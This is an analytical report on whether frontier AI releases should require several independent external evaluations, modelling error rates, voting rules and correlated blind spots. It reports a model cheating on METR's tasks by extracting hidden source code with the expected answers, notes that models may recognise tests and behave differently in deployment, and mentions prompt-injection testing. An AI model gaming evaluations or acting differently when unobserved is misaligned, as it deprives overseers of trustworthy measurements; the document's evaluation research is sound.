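# Requiring several independent external evaluations of AI systems

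## What is an external evaluation, and what would a second one add?

An external evaluation is an assessment of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation that does not develop the system. These evaluations matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer has to judge whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether it might do damage that nobody asked for.

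Developers do much of this testing themselves. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside testers' findings contributed to its decision to launch. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency, gives the usual reason for bringing in outsiders: a company has the best access to its own system, but it may also be more forgiving of it.

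In the autumn of 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The promise covers only one evaluator. A stricter rule would require several evaluations before release, on the reasoning that two inspectors catch more problems than one. The question is whether this would make the release decision more reliable.

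### What an evaluator does

Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, including those its developer would not let the public use. For instance, the nonprofit SecureBio has a virology test of 322 questions, mostly about why a laboratory experiment went wrong and how to fix it. Capability evaluators often ask for a version of the model that does not refuse requests, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows.

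Other evaluations look at behaviour, especially things the model does unasked, such as lying or stepping outside its assigned task. Still others test safeguards, the measures meant to keep users from getting dangerous help. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one such test of an OpenAI model released in June 2026. The model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on that test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

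An evaluator can also examine the company. In 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one form of such work in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The reviewer reads the developer's whole argument, from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough, and looks for gaps, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none.

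METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how messy an external evaluation can be. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. But the model kept cheating, on one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. That last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400.

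METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion was probably right, since OpenAI later judged that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, did not meet even the lower "High" threshold, although that is the developer's own opinion. But METR, an outside evaluator, had relied partly on the developer's figures after its own test failed to give a usable answer.

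### False passes and false alarms

Suppose an evaluator must say whether a system is within an agreed limit on acceptable risk. The evaluator can mistakenly clear a system whose risk is above the limit (a false pass) or fail one whose risk is within it (a false alarm).

Reducing false passes tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions, and a score above 80% counts as a sign that the model needs stronger safeguards. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. Counting refusals as wrong risks a false pass, since a user who gets around them may obtain the knowledge the model withheld, while counting them all as right risks a false alarm. OpenAI took the more cautious approach and counted them as right, but the test results alone could not have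 shown which reading was correct.

Even a well-scored test is uncertain evidence about what happens after release, because the evaluator may not have brought out everything the model can do. OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompting, further training or longer runs could produce more than its testers or their outside partners saw. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, gives new evaluators a similar warning. It adds that results can also overstate a model's capabilities if the evaluator tunes the model too closely to the test. Short access can also limit what an evaluator finds. NPR reported that SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, while AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted,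 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Test conditions also differ from real use. In one evaluation, Anthropic tested whether its model could conduct an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model had been working on simulated people. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear harmless in every test and act differently once in use.

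Most of these problems make a false pass more likely. A model that doesn't produce a working cyberattack during a test may still be able to, because the evaluator may not have asked in the right way, whereas producing one shows that it can. There are exceptions, such as a model that scores well because the test questions were in its training data. But a pass is generally weaker evidence than a fail, and this is the best argument for having a second evaluator test the model.

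### Three meanings of "independent"

Proposals for a second evaluation nearly always say that it should be independent. The word can mean at least three things, and an evaluation can be independent in one sense but not in another.

Independence most commonly means that the evaluator has no financial or governance tie to the developer, but it is a matter of degree. SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover the costs of some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it gives developers no power to remove unfavourable findings. Donations fund METR, but AI companies give it model access and free usage. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the exercise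 as robust formal oversight. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an evaluator must be free of undue influence from both the developer and whoever supplies the computing power and model access that the tests need.

"Independent" can also mean that evaluators work without seeing each other's results, as when a doctor gives a second opinion before reading the first. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol was not independent of OpenAI's in this sense. METR was right to use all the evidence it had, but its conclusion and OpenAI's therefore count as less than two separate findings.

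The third meaning is statistical. Two evaluators' errors are independent if, among systems that are in fact too risky, learning that one evaluator has wrongly passed a system does not change the odds that the other has wrongly passed it too. (The same goes for false alarms among acceptable systems.) The chance that both miss the danger is then the product of their separate chances of missing it:

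$$P(\text{both pass}) = P(\text{A passes}) \times P(\text{B passes}).$$

A repeated check is useful mostly because of the third property, statistically independent errors, which the other two do not guarantee. Suppose two evaluators, A and B, test the same 100 models, all of which are above the risk limit. Neither evaluator takes money from developers or sees the other's work, and each wrongly passes 20 models. If their errors are statistically independent, B wrongly passes a fifth of the 20 that A missed, so both pass only 4 of the dangerous models.

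Now suppose that A and B both rely on the same published set of biology questions, and that 15 of the 100 models are dangerous because of a laboratory skill those questions do not cover. Both evaluators pass all 15. Each also makes 5 other mistakes at random among the remaining 85 models. These mistakes seldom overlap, so about 15 dangerous models get past both evaluators. Each evaluator is as accurate as before, and neither has been bribed or has copied the other's answers. If either evaluator can block a release, adding B now stops about 5 dangerous models that A would have let through, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

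The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. SecureBio ran its 322 virology questions on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI uses a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio in its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The International Network advises most evaluators to start by surveying the public benchmarks. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private, which helps show whether a model has merely learned the answers but doesn't help detect a danger that no question was written to find.

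### The same risk twice, or two different risks

GPT-5.6 Sol had at least two external evaluations before its wider release. METR looked at software and AI research, and SecureBio looked at biology, so neither repeated the other's check. If SecureBio had wrongly concluded that the model was no use to a bioterrorist, METR's programming tasks would not have revealed the mistake. This arrangement, in which each evaluator judges a different risk, is division of labour. A check is repeated only when there is redundancy, meaning that several evaluators judge the same risk.

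The outside work on GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern. SecureBio again covered biology, while the security company Irregular measured the model's hacking ability in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute studied how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, and the firm Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in a web page or document could hijack it. This breadth is valuable because only wider coverage keeps untested risks from passing by default. But if a law required "several external evaluations" without specifying what they should cover, a developer could comply with one evaluation of each risk, and no second evaluator would check any of the findings.

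The Frontier Model Forum makes nearly the same distinction when it describes the purpose of outside assessors. Assessors may supplement the developer's expertise in a specialised field, which is usually division of labour. Or they may re-examine something the developer has already tested, either by checking or re-running the original test or by using their own method. Re-running a test is a good way to catch mistakes. For example, OpenAI configured a health benchmark wrongly and had to correct some of Astra's published scores nearly three weeks after the first version of the system card. But repeating a test will not reveal a danger it was not built to detect, so a different method has a better chance of finding one.

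A single external evaluation is often a model's second evaluation, after the developer's own. For example, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic's in-house view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. A rule requiring several external evaluations would add another by someone who, unlike the developer, has no product to sell.

A report that lists several organisations may still describe only one evaluation. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and the researchers found no record of Kenya running the models. Kenya's work may well have improved the shared evaluation, but it was not a separate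 evaluation that could have exposed a mistake in the others' work.

Mandatory redundancy may not make release decisions much more reliable, for two main reasons. One is false alarms. If every evaluator has a veto, each new one is another chance to stop a system that was within the limit, and less strict ways of combining the verdicts give up some of the protection the extra evaluator was meant to provide. The other is shared error, as with the 15 models above. A second evaluator who misses what the first one missed adds cost and delay without making the decision safer, and may also make people more confident in it.

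## How much do more evaluators help if their errors are independent?

Adding evaluators helps most when their errors are statistically independent. Suppose each evaluator has a false-pass rate of 20% (the share of dangerous systems, those above the risk limit, that it passes) and a false-alarm rate of 10% (the share of acceptable systems that it fails). These numbers are invented, but the false-pass rate is set higher because a pass is generally weaker evidence than a fail.

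### Combining the verdicts

If three such evaluators assess a system under the weakest-result rule, one fail blocks release. A dangerous system then gets through only if all three wrongly pass it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, 25 times less often than with a single evaluator. But an acceptable system also needs all three to pass it, which happens only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The false-alarm rate therefore rises from 10% to 27.1%.

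Under the majority rule, a dangerous system passes if at least two of the three evaluators miss the danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. The chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, because there are three possible pairs. The false-pass rate is therefore 10.4%, and the same method gives a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Under the best-result rule, a system fails only if all three evaluators flag it, so 48.8% of dangerous systems pass and 0.1% of acceptable systems fail.

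One formula covers all these rules. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use it to study how groups of fallible people choose projects. If *n* evaluators each pass a system with probability *p*, and release requires at least *k* passes, the chance of release is

$$h(k,n,p)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Each term is the chance of exactly *j* passes, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which *j* evaluators give them. In the running example, the false-pass rate is *h*(*k*, *n*, 0.2) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − *h*(*k*, *n*, 0.9). The weakest-result rule sets *k* = *n*, the second-best rule sets *k* = 2, the best-result rule sets *k* = 1, and the majority rule sets *k* to the smallest whole number above *n*/2. The false-pass rate simplifies to 0.2ⁿ under the weakest-result rule and 1 − 0.8ⁿ under the best-result rule.

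The table gives the false-pass rate and then the false-alarm rate for groups of up to five.

| Rule | 1 evaluator | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-result | 20% / 10% | 4% / 19% | 0.8% / 27.1% | 0.2% / 34.4% | 0.03% / 41.0% |
| Majority | 20% / 10% | 4% / 19% | 10.4% / 2.8% | 2.7% / 5.2% | 5.8% / 0.9% |
| Second-best | – | 4% / 19% | 10.4% / 2.8% | 18.1% / 0.4% | 26.3% / 0.05% |
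| Best-result | 20% / 10% | 36% / 1% | 48.8% / 0.1% | 59.0% / 0.01% | 67.2% / 0.001% |

With two evaluators, the majority rule is the same as the weakest-result rule, because one pass out of two is not more than half. So a law that required exactly two evaluations would have to either give each evaluator a veto or let one pass decide. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a third evaluator. With more evaluators and a suitable *k*, both can become as small as one likes. Sah and Stiglitz remark that a group could easily reach perfect decisions if evaluations cost nothing, but this depends on the errors being independent.

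### Why "two passes suffice" becomes weaker

The second-best rule becomes weaker as evaluators are added, because a system needs only two passes however many evaluators test it. Its false-pass rate rises from 4% with two evaluators to 10.4% with three, 18.1% with four, 26.3% with five and 62% with ten. With five or more, a dangerous system is more likely to pass than if a single evaluator had tested it.

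This happens because only the passes count. With two evaluators, two passes mean that everybody agreed. With five, they may mean that three evaluators found the system too dangerous. An extra evaluator can never turn a release into a block, but can turn a block into a release by supplying the missing pass. The chance of that is

$$h(k,n+1,p)-h(k,n,p)=\binom{n}{k-1}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k+1},$$

which is always positive. Going from two evaluators to three, for example, exactly one of the original two must have passed the dangerous system (32%) and the newcomer must pass it too (20%), which adds 6.4 percentage points. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that a larger committee should require more approvals, although the number should grow more slowly than the committee.

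Some financial regulations apply the rule to credit ratings, and American drug regulation long had something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wanted at least two convincing trials before approving a drug. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017) point out in *A simulation study of the strength of evidence* that the FDA did not specify how many unsuccessful trials a company could run alongside them. They simulated drugs with exactly two successes in 2, 3, 4, 5 or 20 trials, then measured how strongly all the data together supported each drug. The more trials there had been, the weaker the support. In one set of simulations, the drug had a small real benefit and each trial compared two groups of 20 patients. In 10.4% of the simulations in this set with two successes in 20 trials, the combined data favoured the hypothesis that the drug did nothing.

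A regulator can correct for the extra attempts by making each test harder. In a drug trial, the usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of success. Two independent trials of such a drug would both succeed about once in 1,600 times, but at least two out of three would succeed nearly three times as often. According to *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023), the threshold for each trial has to fall from 2.5% to 1.45% to restore the original protection. The AI equivalent would be to raise the pass mark whenever a developer brings in another evaluator, but the regulator would need to know how many evaluators there had been. Requiring a fixed proportion of passes is simpler and has much the same effect.

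### Which rule is best?

No rule is best for every purpose, because false passes and false alarms have different costs. Let *D* be the share of submitted systems that are dangerous, *C*ₚ the cost of a false pass and *C*ₐ the cost of a false alarm. The average cost of errors per system is then

$$D\,C_p\times(\text{false-pass rate})+(1-D)\,C_a\times(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The best rule is the one that makes this smallest, and for a given group of evaluators it depends on a single number,

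$$\beta=\frac{D\,C_p}{(1-D)\,C_a}.$$

A high *β* means that dangerous systems are common, or that releasing one does much more harm than blocking an acceptable one. Either is a reason to require more passes.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, a project goes to a second office only if the first approves it, and both must approve. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. These correspond to the weakest-result and best-result rules respectively. The two organisations decide differently only when one evaluator approves a project and the other rejects it, so the choice between them depends only on what to do with such projects.

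In the running example, 18% of acceptable systems get such a mixed verdict from two evaluators, compared with 32% of dangerous ones, so a mixed verdict is a sign of danger. If dangerous and acceptable systems are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, *β* is 1 and both evaluators should have to approve. One approval should be enough only if *β* is below 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. For the equal case, Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that the polyarchy does better when evaluators are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. AI evaluators are probably more likely to accept a dangerous system than to reject an acceptable one, which favours the veto.

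With three evaluators, the majority rule and the weakest-result rule differ only when a system gets two passes and one fail. Acceptable systems get this result 24.3% of the time and dangerous ones 9.6%, so it is about 2.5 times as likely for an acceptable system. The majority rule is therefore better if *β* is below 2.5 and worse if it is above. Requiring just one pass out of three makes sense only if *β* is below 0.07.

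If one submitted system in ten is dangerous, the weakest-result rule is the better choice when a false pass is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, a false pass must be more than about 250 times as harmful. After a false alarm, the developer may lose several weeks of sales and the public several weeks of a useful product. A false pass could help somebody cause a pandemic, although most probably would not. The weakest-result rule therefore seems right for the worst risks, even if dangerous systems are fairly rare. It is harder to defend for risks such as ordinary fraud, where the harm is smaller and easier to reverse.

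Even three passes may not be enough to justify approving a system. An acceptable system is about 91 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass all three evaluations. If one system in ten is dangerous, and approving a dangerous system is more than about 820 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, blocking every system would be better than relying on these three evaluators. Society would then need better tests, more evaluators or safer systems to begin with.

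Groups of more than two evaluators can use many rules between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy, and these usually do better than either extreme. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a reply to Sah and Stiglitz's work, finds that the two pure forms generally involve some inefficiency.

Running the evaluations one after another doesn't change the error rates, but it lets a hierarchy stop at the first fail. In the running example, a dangerous system would go through only 1.24 evaluations on average, and an acceptable one 2.71, instead of three each. But if each evaluation takes 20 working days, three in a row take 60, and the delay falls mostly on acceptable systems.

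### More evaluators or a stricter evaluator?

A single evaluator can also reduce false passes by requiring a better result. Adding another evaluator is worthwhile only if it helps more than this stricter requirement would. The two options are easiest to compare using scores.

In a simple example, evaluators give each system a safety score out of 100, and the pass mark is 70. Each score equals the system's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A system whose true score is 72 should pass, and one evaluator would pass it 66% of the time. If three evaluators score it and the lowest score decides, it passes only 28% of the time.

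The lowest of several scores tends to be the one with the most negative error, so it is biased downwards. The average bias is 0.56 standard deviations with two scores, 0.85 with three (which the CBU statistics Wiki confirms) and 1.16 with five. The average lowest score for the system above is therefore about 67.8, more than two points below the pass mark. A regulator who sets a threshold for one evaluator and later applies it to the lowest of three scores has made the standard stricter without changing the threshold.

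Part of the improvement from the weakest-result rule comes from this extra strictness. To estimate how much, assume that all dangerous systems have one true score and all acceptable systems another. For one evaluator to have a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the two scores must be about 2.1 standard deviations apart. If that evaluator raised the pass mark until only 0.8% of dangerous systems passed, it would also fail 61% of acceptable ones. Three evaluators achieve the same false-pass rate with a false-alarm rate of only 27.1%, so they add information as well as strictness. Lowering the pass mark by 0.85 standard deviations cancels the bias. Three evaluators under the weakest-result rule then have a false-pass rate of 12.6% and a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, both lower than one evaluator's.

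Sah and Stiglitz reach the related conclusion that, in their model of noisy scores, the best threshold is lower for each office in a hierarchy than for each firm in a polyarchy, because somebody else will check what the office approves. This adjustment can change which organisation is better. With fixed error rates, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example where each organisation chooses its own thresholds, the polyarchy does better when more than half of the projects are bad. A regulator should therefore choose the combining rule and the thresholds together, because comparing rules with the thresholds fixed can mislead.

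Averaging the scores does better still, at least under these assumptions, because pass-or-fail verdicts discard information about how close each result was. With a suitable pass mark, the average of three scores gives the same 0.8% false-pass rate and a false-alarm rate of only about 10%. Held gives an example from drug trials, where two out of three trials must meet a threshold: a useless drug would produce results as good no more than 1.45% of the time. In the example, a useless drug would do as well as each of the first two trials 2% of the time, and as well as the third 0.1% of the time. The three results together are overwhelming evidence that the drug works, but the rule rejects it because only one trial met the threshold.

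But averaging is dangerous when evaluators look for different things. Zhan, Kunz and Stallard (2022), in *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?*, compare analysing two trials separately with analysing their combined data. If the drug has the same effect on the patients in both trials, the combined analysis is less likely to approve an ineffective drug or reject an effective one. If the effect differs, the combined analysis doesn't always protect against wrongly approving the drug, since a very good result in one trial can hide the lack of any benefit in the other.

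The majority rule also has this weakness. Held simulated three trials of a drug that worked in only two of the three trial settings, where each trial had a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The two-out-of-three rule declared success 47% of the time, compared with 7% for a rule requiring success in all three, with both rules set to approve completely useless drugs equally rarely. Similarly, if only one of three AI evaluators has a method that can reveal a particular danger, a majority vote lets the other two evaluators' uninformative passes outweigh the one useful result. Held tentatively recommends a compromise that adds up the three measures of doubt and requires the total to be small, so a strong result can make up for a slightly weak one but not for a very weak one.

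A larger test is sometimes as good as another evaluator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. A test of 313 prompts, the size of the public benchmark StrongREJECT, would find no harmful answer 73.1% of the time. If three evaluators each drew their own 313 prompts, all three would miss the problem 39% of the time, and one evaluator with 939 prompts would miss it equally often. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, however many organisations share the work. When the only source of error is a small sample, paying one evaluator to run a longer test is probably cheaper than hiring two more.

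### Trying again after a fail

So far, each system has had only one chance to pass. In practice, a developer whose system fails will probably want to try again, and the rules above allow it.

Suppose that three evaluators judge a dangerous system under the weakest-result rule, that the developer resubmits it unchanged after each fail, and that every judgement is fresh, with new and independent errors. If the chance of clearance on each attempt is *h*, the chance of at least one clearance in *m* attempts is

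$$1-(1-h)^m.$$

Here *h* is 0.8%, so five attempts raise the chance to 3.9%, and 20 attempts raise it to 15%. Resubmission in effect applies the best-result rule across attempts, even if a strict rule governs each one. Three evaluators with vetoes still work fairly well. Over five attempts, a dangerous system would have a 67% chance of getting through with one evaluator and a 42% chance with a majority of three.

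Banning second attempts would also block acceptable systems that wrongly failed the first time. Allowing one resubmission to the three evaluators would cut the false-alarm rate from 27.1% to 7.3%, while only doubling the false-pass rate, to 1.6%. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for all but the most serious risks. Resubmission becomes a problem when attempts are unlimited or nobody counts them.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated what happens when an AI system leaves the market and seeks certification again up to 24 times. The limit was a failure rate of 5%, and each audit had at most a 5% chance of certifying a system exactly at that limit. On each occasion there was a 30% chance that the system was unacceptable. If the unacceptable systems were right at the limit, repeating the same audit produced at least one false certification in 23% of the simulated histories.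 If they failed 8% of their tasks, it almost never did. Repeated attempts are therefore mainly a way through for borderline systems, at least if the audit is large and has no blind spots.

deVadoss also tried halving the permitted chance of error at each new attempt. This kept the risk of any false certification to about 1%, but the audits then certified only 21% of the acceptable systems, instead of 94%. A milder version, with a limit on attempts, might be more practical for AI evaluations.

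The arithmetic becomes less certain when developers change the system between attempts, as they usually should. If a fix removes the danger, a later pass is correct. If the developer has a 50% chance of making the system acceptable after each fail, the chance that the system gets clearance while it is still dangerous, over five attempts under the weakest-result rule, is 1.5% rather than 3.9%.

But a developer may also fix what the evaluators noticed and leave the underlying problem in place. Training a model to refuse the particular questions it answered last time could make it look safer without making it much safer. Suppose that each evaluator's chance of wrongly passing the system rises by 10 percentage points with each attempt, from 20% on the first to 60% on the fifth. The system then has a 38% chance of being cleared at least once in the five attempts, about ten times the chance for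 an unchanged system.

Something like this can happen when a model keeps revising its answers until they pass an automatic check. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models, Ornith and Gemma, answered 72 tasks and tried again when a public check rejected an answer. Separate final tests then showed which accepted answers were correct. For Ornith, 17 of the 54 answers that the check accepted on the first try were wrong, as were 8 of the 15 that it accepted later. For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 and 2 of 13. Ornith's accepted answers were therefore wrong much more often on later tries than on the first, but Gemma's were not. Tasks that needed another try were probably harder, which may explain some of Ornith's result, and the numbers are small.

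An evaluator testing a resubmitted AI system therefore needs to know what the developer changed, and should test for the danger with questions the developer has not seen. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell a repaired system from one that has only become better at passing the evaluation.

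## How much of the gain survives when evaluators make the same errors?

In the running example, a second evaluator with a veto lowers the false-pass rate from 20% to 4%, but only if the two evaluators' errors are statistically independent. The more errors they share, the less the second evaluator lowers the rate.

### Adding correlation to the example

Let *b* be each evaluator's false-pass rate, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two evaluators always make the same ones. The chance that both miss the danger is

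$$P(\text{both miss}) = b^2 + r\,b(1-b).$$

The *b*² is the result under independence, and the rest is the effect of correlation. One way to picture it is that evaluator B copies A's verdict with probability *r* and otherwise judges independently. With *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, both miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4% of dangerous systems, instead of 4%. Once A has missed a danger, B has a 52% chance of missing it too. The second evaluator still roughly halves the number of false passes, but no longer divides it by five. (For the two evaluators in the earlier example who shared a set of biology questions, the correlation was about 0.7.)

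Under the weakest-result rule, correlated false alarms reduce the share of acceptable systems that the pair fails. Each evaluator fails 10% of acceptable systems. If these errors also have a correlation of 0.4, both evaluators fail the same acceptable system 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of the time. At least one of them fails it 10% + 10% − 4.6% = 15.4% of the time, compared with 19% under independence. A correlated second evaluator therefore catches fewer unacceptable systems but also blocks fewer acceptable ones. The two correlations need not be equal. If evaluators share blind spots but raise false alarms independently, the pair has a 10.4% false-pass rate and a 19% false-alarm rate.

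Correlated errors also weaken the case for hiring a second evaluator rather than making the first one stricter. If scores are again normally distributed, a single evaluator would have to fail about 35% of acceptable systems to match an independent pair's 4% false-pass rate, while the pair fails 19%. To match a correlated pair's 10.4% false-pass rate, the single evaluator would have to fail about 19%, while the pair fails 15.4%. Correlation therefore reduces the pair's advantage from about 16 percentage points to about 4.

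### Hazards that nobody can see

With three evaluators, the correlation between each pair's errors no longer determines how often all three miss a dangerous system. If both evaluators in each pair miss 10.4% of dangerous systems, all three might miss between 0.8% and 10.4%, depending on how much the pairs' shared misses overlap. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe how computer programs fail together.

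A shared blind spot is the worst case. Suppose that 10 of each evaluator's 20 percentage points of false passes come from hazards that no evaluator can see. The other 90% of dangerous systems have visible hazards, and each evaluator misses a ninth of these at random. The chance that all *n* evaluators miss the danger is then

$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{n}.$$

This is 11.1% for two evaluators and 10.1% for three, and it never falls below 10%. The table compares it with independent errors and with a milder pattern, in which hazards range smoothly from obvious to very hard to see. (The milder pattern uses a beta distribution of difficulty, with a mean miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.4.)

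| Evaluators, each with a veto | Independent errors | Smoothly varying difficulty | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

The last two columns are almost the same for two evaluators but very different for ten. A regulator who had measured only how often pairs of evaluators agree could hardly tell which pattern applied, so could not judge whether a fifth evaluator was worth paying for. If evaluators share a blind spot but their false alarms are independent, going from two evaluators to five lowers the false-pass rate by about one percentage point and raises the false-alarm rate from 19% to 41%.

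Engineers have long had to allow for such common causes in hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a usual shortcut of estimating the chance that, when one component fails, a common cause has disabled the others. Littlewood cites data, which he calls scanty, that put this chance between 7% and 40%. In the blind-spot example it is 50%. If AI evaluators fell within the hardware range, the floor on the false-pass rate would be between 1.4% and 8% instead of 10%, which is still above what independence predicts for three or more evaluators.

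### Why evaluators who work separately still fail together

Evaluators' errors will be correlated if some dangers are harder to find than others, even when the evaluators don't talk to each other or copy each other's tests.

Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software. Several programmers write the same program without communicating, and some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Applied to evaluators, let *θ* be the share of all competent evaluators who would miss a particular hazard. For any one hazard, two evaluators picked at random make independent errors, so both miss it with probability *θ*². Averaging over all hazards gives

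$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = b^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where *b* is now the average of *θ*. The variance cannot be negative, so on average the pair can never do better than independence, and it matches independence only if every hazard is equally hard. Someone who learns that the first evaluator missed a danger has reason to think that it was a hard one, and therefore that the second evaluator probably missed it too.

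For example, suppose that half of the dangerous models reveal the danger in a single answer, while the other half are dangerous only when they work on a task for hours. Evaluators who rely on sets of questions miss 5% of the first group and 35% of the second, or 20% overall. Two such evaluators would both miss 0.05² = 0.25% of the first group and 0.35² = 12.25% of the second, or 6.25% overall, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is only 0.14. For difficulty alone to produce a correlation of 0.4, miss rates would have to vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points around the mean of 20%.

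Small variations in how difficult inputs are matter when people expect very high reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut failures by a factor of more than 100,000. Because some inputs are harder than others in the model, the vote cuts failures by a factor of only about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five.

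Majority voting also works poorly for hazards that most evaluators would miss. If 60% of evaluators would miss a hazard, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and larger groups miss it more often. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven programs are better than either five or nine, because further programs mostly add wrong votes on the hardest inputs. Under the weakest-result rule, which gives each evaluator a veto, a group of three misses the hazard only if all three evaluators do, which happens 22% of the time. Vetoes are therefore more valuable for hard hazards, as long as at least a few evaluators can see them.

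### Choosing methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the difficulty to depend on the method. If A's method misses a hazard with probability *θ*<sub>A</sub> and B's with probability *θ*<sub>B</sub>, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = b_A b_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

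The covariance is positive if the same hazards are hard for both methods to detect. It is negative if B tends to catch the hazards that A tends to miss, and the pair then performs better than it would if their errors were independent.

Suppose the second evaluator in the example above gives models long tasks instead of questions and has the opposite strengths, missing 35% of single-answer dangers and 5% of long-task dangers. The chance that both evaluators miss a danger of either kind is then 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75%. Each evaluator still misses 20% overall, but the pair lets through less than a third as many dangerous models as two evaluators who both use questions (6.25%).

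The best second evaluator may be inaccurate overall. Suppose a specialist misses every single-answer danger but only 10% of the long-task dangers, or 55% overall. Then 4.25% of dangerous models would get past both the specialist and the original evaluator, which is still better than 6.25%. This works only if the specialist has a veto. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that under majority voting, using different methods can make a group of three less reliable.

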